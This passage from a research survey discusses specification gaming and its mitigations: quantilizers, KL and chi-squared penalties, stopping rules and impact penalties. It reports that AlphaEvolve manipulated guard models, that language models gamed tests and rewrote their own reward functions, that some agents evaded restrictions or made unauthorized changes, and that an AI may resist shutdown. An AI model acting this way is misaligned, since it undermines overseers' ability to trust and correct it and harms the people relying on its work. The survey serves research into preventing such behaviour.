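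A search can move from honest solutions to gaming while its score rises steadily, as AlphaEvolve did on a logic puzzle. Three guards, each played by a cheap language model, stood in front of three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third was truthful only about a particular door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules, but the questions were so complicated that the guards misunderstood them, and the average prize was only $83. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried to manipulate the guards into abandoning their roles, and the average rose in steps to $110.

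The perfect honest strategy scored lower than the manipulative one because the guards made mistakes. Premise 4 held here even though the puzzle itself has an honest solution that no strategy can beat.

Sometimes a search neglects what the verifier omits without exploiting it. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a way to tile an n × n grid that would work for every n, but they scored the results only when n was a perfect square. It found the best possible tiling for perfect squares, but its results for other grids, which did not affect the score, were inconsistent.

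A stricter check at the end catches many of these errors. For a problem about polynomials, the researchers tested the finished constructions at more points than the search had used. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another project that used AlphaEvolve, relied on visual displays to notice when a perfect score came from weak tests or a faulty scoring system. A final check requires someone to know what it should establish. A mathematician can usually state the exact condition, but an operator who has never thought about the load on another company's service has no stricter check to run.

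### A cleaning robot and a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) turns the cleaning robot example into an experiment. The simulated robot works on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. It can move, vacuum, or put a rug over dirt. It carries at most one unit of dirt at a time, and each run lasts 40 steps. The proxy counts the squares, apart from the bin, that do not look dirty. It starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward counts the units of dirt the robot delivers to the bin.

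Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. The policy that covered dirt had an average final proxy score of 24.0 and delivered nothing. The honest policy averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. The scores were nearly equal, but covering takes a single action, while a delivery takes a long sequence of actions that a learner is unlikely to discover by chance.

Osei then trained two agents on a single layout. Both received a reward of 1 whenever a square stopped looking dirty, along with some guidance toward the dirt and the bin. The second agent also lost 2 each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

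| Final run | Proxy only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |

Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated gaming from the final policy, but the paper's own accounting contradicts this. Dirt can disappear from the sensor's view in only three ways: the robot covers it, delivers it, or picks it up and keeps it. So

rise in proxy score = units delivered + units covered + units kept

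The second agent raised the score by 3, delivered 2 units and covered none, so it was still carrying one unit when the run ended. Osei's tally records this unit as a cost of 1. For the first agent, the tally gives a rise of 2, but a final score of 23 implies a rise of 3. This agent probably kept the missing unit.

Gaming therefore decreased but did not end. The second agent may have kept its unit only because it navigated poorly, which is how Osei explains the dirt that remained. But keeping the unit could also have increased its discounted reward. The agent discounts the future by 5% per step, so a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts as 0.98, slightly less than the 1 it earns for picking up dirt.

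It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back toward those of the agent without a penalty. Training an agent with the demonstrations but no penalty would have separated their effects.

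Osei's equation gives a guarantee if the designer replaces the penalty with a hard limit. If the robot can cover or keep at most K units of dirt, it must deliver at least the rise in its proxy score minus K. This holds because Osei built the world and could list every way to make dirt disappear. If the room had a door and the robot could push dirt into the hallway, the proxy score would rise without the robot delivering, covering or keeping any dirt, and the guarantee would fail. The experiment included no such unlisted option, so it could not test whether a constraint shifts gaming to one.

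### Does gaming grow with capability?

Greater capability helps a system find gaps (premise 5), but it also improves the system's performance on the intended task, which can make exploiting a gap less rewarding by comparison.

*AI Finds A Way* describes cases in which greater skill may have helped an agent find an exploit or avoid one. Earlier algorithms had not discovered the hallucination trick in NetHack, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more effectively. In Minecraft, an agent learned a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The agent earned the reward for the item but could not use it to make anything else. Another agent, which had learned from the opening minutes of human games, did not exploit the glitch. The researchers attributed this to its greater skill at real crafting, which leads to tools that earn more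 reward.

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents in several simulated environments often earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward sometimes dropped suddenly past a certain level of capability. Their agents learned specific tasks by reinforcement learning. Recent measurements on language models often show the opposite trend.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives language models tasks that require tools and counts how often they take an illegitimate shortcut. Some of its results are:

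| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

In one benchmark, the two models that solved the most tasks did not game any. The highest rate of gaming was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, compares this with the 0.6% rate for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that the kind of training can matter more than general ability, although the comparison covers only one family of models. The survey warns against pooling rates from different tests and does not infer a general effect of scale.

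Two tests of programming agents also found less gaming in stronger models. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that gaming declined with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but all three commercial coding agents in its main test gamed some problems, even when the instructions were unambiguous. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better an agent does on tests it can see than on hidden ones. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, and the difference was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. The difference can reflect lack of skill as well as gaming, because a weak model's program can fail hidden tests even after an honest attempt.

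Task difficulty may explain part of the trend. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games with deliberate loopholes and found that most cheated more as the games became harder. Any fixed benchmark is easier for a stronger model, so that model would be expected to cheat less on it. But people also give stronger models harder work, so the rate of gaming in actual use may not fall. In the same tests, instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it, and agents that remembered earlier games tended to cheat again once they had started.

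Tests with deliberate loopholes don't show how often models would game ordinary tasks, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the key uncertainty. The review discusses a 2024 experiment in which language models practiced on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own agents had sometimes worked around restrictions. Such reports show that the behavior occurs outside experiments designed to elicit it, but they don't show how often unless they also give the number of tasks that went as intended.

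If gamed attempts score highest, the rate of gaming per attempt, even if accurate, understates the risk for an operator who keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts. With a rate of 0.6% and 100 independent attempts at each task, at least one attempt would be gamed in about 45% of tasks, and the operator would keep a gamed result in those tasks.

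## Whether weaker optimization helps

An operator who does not know what a certificate omits can still limit how hard the agent searches. The gentle controller at the wall stayed safe, even though its filter ignored the motor's lag, because it used only a fifth of the speed the filter allowed. Weak optimization deliberately limits how far a system departs from ordinary behavior to pursue its objective. How much it helps depends on how rarely gaps occur in ordinary behavior.

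### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a human might choose, weighted by how likely the human is to choose each one. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 100%, it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer over the same plans.

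Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer drops every plan outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. The probability Q(a) that it picks plan a therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

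The expected harm is thus at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. The proof does not depend on what the harm is, so it covers variables that nobody has thought of. It also holds no matter how well the harmful plans score.

If c(a) is 1 for a gap and 0 for any other plan, expected harm is the probability of picking a gap. With q = 1% and a base rate of 0.01%, the quantilizer picks a gap at most 1% of the time. A base rate of 1% raises the bound to 100%, which rules nothing out. At that base rate, if gaps outscore all other plans, they fill the top hundredth and the quantilizer always picks one.

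Keeping the best of 100 random drafts also makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as before. In that worst case it picks a gap 63% of the time, so it is somewhat safer than the quantilizer, but it scores lower. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the quantilizer averages 99.5 and the best of 100 drafts averages 99.0. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any strategy with the same limit on how much more likely a plan can become.

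### Where a trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their expected error. Random testing is one approach, but an operator needs about 30,000 tests without a single gap to be 95% confident that the base rate of gaps is below 0.01%.

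Experience can sometimes replace such tests. If engineers have run tens of thousands of similar plans and no other company has complained, overloads are probably rare, even if nobody counted requests. This inference requires that the engineers worked under the same quotas, because a tight processor quota can lead people as well as agents to fetch answers instead of computing them. Filtering the plans afterward can also raise the base rate. If the filter approves only a tenth of the engineers' plans, gaps could be ten times as common among the approved plans as among all of them.

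A good average record can also hide harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) separates true performance into a score available to the agent and an implicit part that is not. Suppose 1% of the engineers' plans do 100 units of hidden damage and another 1% do 100 units of hidden good, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the damaging plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% does 100 units of damage every time. Its guarantee therefore requires a limit on hidden benefits. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

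Carey also compared quantilizers with imitators and ordinary reinforcement learning agents on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the fully optimized robot leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers had better true performance than the optimized agents on all three tasks. They did substantially better than the imitators only on the hopping task with q = 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

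### Many decisions in a row

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that choices that are each ordinary can form a very unusual sequence. Suppose a tenth of the engineers' plans send many requests to the other company's service, and the service fails only after ten such plans in a row. If engineers choose each plan independently, a given run of ten has a one in ten billion chance of causing a failure. If these plans score highest, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks one every time, and the service fails after ten plans.

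Quantilizing each of ten plans separately makes each one at most ten times as likely as its base probability, but these factors multiply, so a run of ten plans can become up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole runs avoids this. If runs that cause a failure have a base probability of one in ten billion, an agent that ranks complete runs and picks from the top tenth has at most a one in a billion chance of causing a failure. However, the agent must score each run as a whole before it starts, and it cannot quantilize again when something unexpected happens.

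*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to policies, which choose actions in response to the current state. It assumes that the unknown harm is a penalty attached to individual states. The state would then have to include the length of the service's queue, because the harm builds up from past requests.

### A limit on average concentration

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each option can become. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, whose theorems describe when search favors gaps, also gives a bound based on a looser limit. Let R(y) be the probability of option y in a random draw from the approved options, and π(y) the probability that the system chooses it. The coverage coefficient is

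C = Σ π(y)²/R(y)

It equals 1 if the system chooses at random and grows as the system concentrates on fewer options. C − 1 is also known as the chi-squared divergence. If b is the base rate and p the probability that the system chooses a gap, then

|p − b| ≤ √((C − 1)·b·(1 − b))

To see why, let w = π/R be the factor by which the system changes an option's probability. In random draws, w has mean 1 and variance C − 1. The difference p − b is the covariance between w and whether the option is a gap, so it cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, √(C − 1) and √(b(1 − b)).

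With a base rate of 1% and C = 5, the right-hand side is about 0.20, so the system may choose a gap in up to about 21% of cases. A quantilizer with q = 20% also has C = 5, but its stricter limit gives a much tighter bound.

| Base rate | Any system with C = 5 | Quantilizer with q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 21% | 5% |
| 10% | 70% | 50% |

A system can keep C low on average while making a few rare options far more likely, and those options may be gaps. The limit is also strict for long searches, because keeping the best of ten approved drafts already gives a C of about 5.3, and keeping the best of 256 gives about 128.

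Wachi and colleagues designed a sampler that keeps C low. It clips the scores to a fixed range and subtracts a penalty proportional to C − 1 from the average score. As a result, it gives no weight to options that score below a cutoff and weights the rest by how far they exceed it. In their simulation with a rare class of gaps, this sampler strongly reduced the amplification produced by plain best-of-N.

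A regularized sampler cannot remove gaps that the filter has already approved. Even with C = 1, the system picks them at their base rate. The penalty also weakens a search that happens to favor safe options. When Wachi and colleagues ranked responses with the Skywork reward model, which made search safer, plain best-of-256 returned gaps 6.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the regularized sampler.

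### Penalties for leaving the original model

Developers of language models often limit optimization with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgments of responses, then train the language model to earn high rewards without departing too far from its original behavior. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, the divergence is

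KL = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the trained model's responses have become.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens as this divergence grows. One "gold" reward model took the place of human judgment, and a separate proxy guided the optimization. With d = √KL, the gold score from reinforcement learning followed the formula

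R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. This curve rises, peaks and then falls, and it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but brought no measurable gain in gold score. Stopping at the same divergence without a penalty would have done about as well.

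Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train a language model without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, and found that it fitted well. A correction meant to stop the models from favoring long answers did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

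More recently, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) related the useful amount of optimization to the amount of training data. With M human comparisons and a limit of K on the divergence, the best achievable performance grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

Once K exceeds about log M, only more data improves performance, and the gain is small. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which improves performance by about 22%. In experiments with a large gold model and smaller proxies, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal an omitted harm if the people making them cannot see it.

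### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A small KL divergence is weak protection if errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that if the score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. They prove this by moving a little probability to outputs that score above a threshold t, and then raising t.

For example, suppose an output of the original model scores above t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. The new model raises this probability to 10/t and scales down the probabilities of the other outputs.

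| Threshold t | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

If the extreme scores come from error, true value barely changes while the proxy improves by 15. If those outputs are also gaps, the model in the middle row produces them a billion times as often as the original did, at a divergence of only 0.02. They still make up one in a thousand of its outputs. Expected harm therefore falls from each row of the table to the next if every gap is equally harmful, but not if harm is proportional to the score.

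The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They also prove that loosening the penalty can raise true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Their tests suggested light tails. A model that, 1% of the time, produced the highest-scoring text they found would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a divergence of over 13.

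But error and true value are probably not independent in practice. Outputs with large errors may tend to have low true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why over-optimization occurs even with reward models that look light-tailed.

### Chi-squared penalties on what a policy does

In the table, the chi-squared divergence grows as the KL divergence vanishes, because it depends on how much more likely each output has become and not on the logarithm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that a base policy produces, and that the new policy does nothing the base policy never does. If each gain is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

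true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38, while a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any improvement.

The divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action in it. Ordinary KL penalties compare only the choices in each situation, so small changes can add up, as with the ten heavy plans. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step soon took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

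Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty with proxies that omitted or underweighted something important. The traffic proxy, for example, was average speed, which the optimized cars raised by blocking highway on-ramps. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
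| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented disaster in every environment. It achieved about five sixths of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose control, but only a ninth in the pandemic simulation. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and an operator who cannot measure an omitted variable cannot tune the penalty this way. In a further test on a language model, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between training runs.

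Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reply that this method's worst-case guarantee is weak. They instead train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the example above, their bound guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.38, although both bounds become positive at the same proxy gain of 0.6. Their policies also had better worst-case results across five environments.

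Both approaches require an estimate of r. Anyone who leaves a harm out of the "true" reward may estimate r too high and then apply too weak a penalty. Liu and colleagues also note that true reward can be arbitrarily bad for actions the base policy never takes.

### Stopping when things get worse

An operator can also let the agent optimize normally but stop it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the point where further optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward, and bounds the reward lost by stopping early.

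A stopping rule can work without measuring the true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward increase in fixed directions that are at most 30 degrees apart. Any step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction then raises the true reward. At first, the optimizer can move straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the edge of the feasible region, it has to move along that edge, and its steps turn away from the proxy's direction. Stopping before they reach 60 degrees avoids any loss, though the true reward might have kept rising for longer. A designer who does not know about a harm could easily assume 30 degrees when the real angle is 80.

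Neth describes a less demanding approach, "chill optimization", which requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. People construct the best proxy they can, optimize it until things get worse, then stop and look for a better one. In the recommendation example, this would stop the system soon after true utility peaked at 20, instead of letting it fall to 14.1.

Neth points out several ways this can fail. People may not notice a decline in something they cannot measure, and the decline may appear only after a delay. If the other company complains ten minutes into the plan with 1,000 requests per second, 480,000 requests are already waiting. The decline may also have another cause, such as a surge in other customers' traffic. An operator could check by switching the agent off at random times and comparing the queues, but only after deciding to measure them. Institutions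 may have legal or other reasons to continue even when a proxy is clearly failing, and an AI system may resist being switched off.

Weaker optimization suits harms that grow gradually. But an agent choosing among separate plans can switch in a single step from a harmless plan to one that exploits a gap in the certificate, with no earlier decline to warn anyone.

### The price of holding back

For many tasks, weak optimization reduces performance only slightly. The table shows the average score of a quantilizer's plans when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and when they follow a bell curve, in which case the score is given in standard deviations above the mean. The last column gives the bound on the gap rate for a base rate of 0.01%.

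| q | Evenly spread scores | Bell curve | Bound on gap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 95 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99.5 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99.995 | 3.96 | 100% |

The score rises most with the first tenfold increase in the bound, and less with each further increase. An operator who stops at q = 10% gets most of the gain with a small fraction of the risk.

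A quantilizer loses much more performance when good plans are rare. If only one base plan in a million solves a hard problem, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a solution. The limit that protects against rare gaps also applies to rare successes, and people often want a capable optimizer because ordinary plans fail.

This creates an incentive to lower q. *Embedded Agency* describes the level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned up, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. An operator who lowers q from 10% to 1% sees better scores almost immediately. Even if the gap rate rises to the full 1%, there is about a 61% chance that the next 50 plans are all harmless, which may encourage the operator to lower q again.

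A quantilizer may also restore the optimization pressure by building or running another optimizer. *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that are also quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely delegate its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution makes doing so unlikely. But engineers routinely use programs that search for the best schedule or the fastest settings. A quantilizer that imitates them may do the same, and its limit on q does not apply to the search inside such a program.

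## Whether impact penalties help

Weak optimization limits how hard an agent searches. An impact penalty leaves the search alone and makes changing the world costly. The agent maximizes

objective − λ · (distance from a baseline)

where the baseline is often the world as it would be if the agent did nothing, and λ sets the price of departing from it. Designers hope to discourage side effects this way without having to list them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how common side effects are. Eleven leading language models each attempted 201 tasks, and 15.2% of the runs changed something that the user had not authorized. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, the share was 12.8%.

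That count includes only what agents write, so a plan that just reads data from another company's service would pass, however many requests it sent. Anyone designing an impact penalty also has to decide which changes count toward the distance.

### A penalty on the wrong variable

For the agent discussed earlier, processor time x and the load z on the other company's service are substitutes. Under a cap of 4 on x, it chooses z = 3, and a queue forms when z exceeds 2.5. Suppose the operator adds a penalty of 5x, measured from an idle baseline of x = 0 and z = 0. A small increase in x now raises the agent's total at a rate of 5 − (x + z), and a small increase in z raises it at a rate of 10 − x − 2z. Both rates are zero at x = 0 and z = 5, so the agent stops using the processor and raises the load to twice the level at which a queue begins.

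With a penalty of 5(x + z), the rate for z becomes 5 − x − 2z. The agent leaves x at 4 and cuts z to 0.5.

| Penalty | Processor time x | Load z | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 5x | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 5x + z | 1 | 4 | yes |
| 5x + 3z | 3 | 2 | no |
| 5(x + z) | 4 | 0.5 | no |

In the third row, the penalty includes the load, but the load is still higher than with no penalty because a unit of z counts much less against the objective than a unit of x. If x and z were complements, a penalty on x alone would help. For example, a penalty of 9x would lower x from 4 to 2 and z from 2 to 1.

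*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a similar example. An AI running a chemical plant is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste. If one reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces less waste, most of it toxic, the penalty favors the toxic reaction. Changing λ does not help, because the AI shuts the plant down if λ is high and releases the toxic waste if it is low.

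*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) gives a condition under which a large enough λ does work. Suppose the baseline is safe, every harmful action is at least κ away from it, and no action scores more than B above it. If λ is at least B/κ, the penalty on any harmful action is at least B, so the action cannot score higher than the baseline after the penalty. When the penalty covers only x, the harmful plan with x = 0 and z = 5 is at distance zero from the baseline, so κ is zero and no λ is large enough.

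If the distance is x + z, κ is 2.5. The highest score under the cap is 41, so the formula gives λ = 16.4. This is far more than necessary, since λ = 1 already prevents the queue. Once λ reaches 10, the agent does nothing.

### Measuring impact without naming the harm

An operator who doesn't know about the load cannot put z in the penalty. Three proposals are meant to measure impact broadly enough to detect harms that nobody has named.

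Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which someone turns the AI on with the world in which nobody ever does. To make the second world possible, the activation signal passes through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The designers choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be a list of values for all of them. The AI estimates the probability of each list in both worlds, and the penalty is the largest difference:

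R = max |P(V if on) − P(V if never on)|

The hope is that a powerful AI could not change the world extensively without disturbing some of these quantities. Nobody has to measure them precisely, because the AI uses its own predictions of them. This also means the AI is not penalized for effects it could not have predicted, such as swinging a close election by serving a voter apricots instead of biscuits.

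Taken literally, the formula can miss a large change. If the AI replaced a billion equally likely lists with a billion different ones, no single probability would change by more than one in a billion. Adding up the differences in probability would solve this. Either version may still miss a smaller harm, such as an overloaded service, that doesn't noticeably affect any of the chosen quantities.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is the average, over all states, of how far reachability has fallen below its value from the baseline, with gains counted as zero. If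 there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and travel time is ignored, an action that makes one state unreachable has a penalty of 0.1, and an action that makes six unreachable has a penalty of 0.6.

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Measuring the agent's overall control over its future can miss the loss of an option, because gaining another can leave the total unchanged.

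*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility preservation, which measures impact using goals instead of states. The agent is given a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal, it estimates how much reward it could earn after a given action and how much after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total for doing nothing and multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on one goal and 6 on another after doing nothing, but only 4 and 5 after breaking a machine. The penalty for breaking the machine is then 7/16, or about 0.44, times λ.

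Turner and colleagues penalize increases as well as decreases in an agent's abilities because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. But the penalty also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of discovering how a plant can capture carbon dioxide at no cost.

### From gridworlds to language models

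The first tests used gridworlds, small simulated grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In one by Krakovna and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal required pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, while a slightly longer path kept the box movable. The agent took the shortest path unless it was given a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, either of which made it take the longer one. However, the researchers tuned the strength of each penalty using a performance measure that included the side effect, which an operator could not do for an unknown harm.

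Turner and colleagues ran five tests, each built around one thing a good agent would not do: wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back in danger, or block a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
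| Attainable utility | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, counting only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, compared with never acting | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |

As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the same baseline as their method and counted increases.

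In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building gray patterns or removing red cells, and the researchers counted damage to green cells as a side effect. Neither the reward nor the researchers' choice of auxiliary goal singled out green cells. The only auxiliary goal was a number that a neural network, trained during random exploration, computed from the agent's view. The table compares agents with and without the penalty.

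| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 28% | higher |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with random new cells | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | similar |

This is the best evidence here that a penalty can protect something nobody named. But the agent could see the green cells, so its designers had omitted them only from the reward. An agent with a plain penalty on changes to the starting pattern caused fewer side effects in the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. It usually earned nothing in the task with random new cells.

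The newest tests penalize specific harms. Overman and Bayati replace auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalize actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default. In two text-based games, five overseers judged an agent's choices for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. With a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and from 30.0% to 8.2% in the other. Reward fell by about 9% and 24%, respectively, although the first drop was within the variation between runs. The default was the action that a language model judged to have the fewest violations, so the method depended on recognizing violations.

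*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test in which language-model agents did each other favors that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% among favors set up as traps. Agents also granted fewer favors overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Automatic reports of the downstream errors a favor had caused seemed to let agents keep helping in safer ways.

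### When lost options reveal a harm

A penalty based on auxiliary goals can reflect the queue at the other company's service if the queue slows the agent's own requests. For example, an auxiliary goal might be to fetch a hundred answers in the next minute. The agent can no longer achieve that goal once a new request takes four minutes. The penalty counts this loss even though no auxiliary goal is defined in terms of the load.

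Suppose instead that the agent's operator has paid for priority service. Other customers wait, but the agent's requests still go straight through. All its auxiliary goals remain as easy to achieve as before, so the penalty is zero. The penalty would reflect the harm if an auxiliary goal depended on the other customers' waiting times, but the agent would need some information about those times.

Relative reachability has the same limit because it compares states in the agent's model. If the model describes only disk space and processor time, worlds with and without a queue are the same state, so creating the queue does not make any state unreachable. The certificate fails for the same reason. A penalty can therefore add protection if it uses a richer description of the world than the certificate, or if the harm also reduces something the agent can detect.

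### Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy is safe under two conditions. The optimizer must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy must value the attributes it includes as people would, given those fixed values. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility.

In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being start at 7 each and use 98 of the 100 units of the resource. If they stay there, revenue and engagement are already at their best combination, 1 and 1, so utility stays at 16. That is higher than the 14.1 reached by unrestricted optimization, but well short of the maximum of 20. If revenue and engagement had started at 0.2 and 1.4, which uses the same amount of the resource, moving them to 1 and 1 would have raised both the proxy and true utility by 0.4.

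To hold an attribute fixed, however, the system usually has to sense it or predict how its actions will affect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the omitted attributes are presumably many and unknown. Still, holding an attribute fixed requires less knowledge than weighting it correctly, since nobody has to decide how much well-being is worth in ad revenue. An operator can sometimes prevent a change without measuring anything, by removing the agent's means of causing it. For example, cutting off access to the other company's service keeps the load at zero, though it lowers the agent's score somewhat.

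### Choosing a baseline

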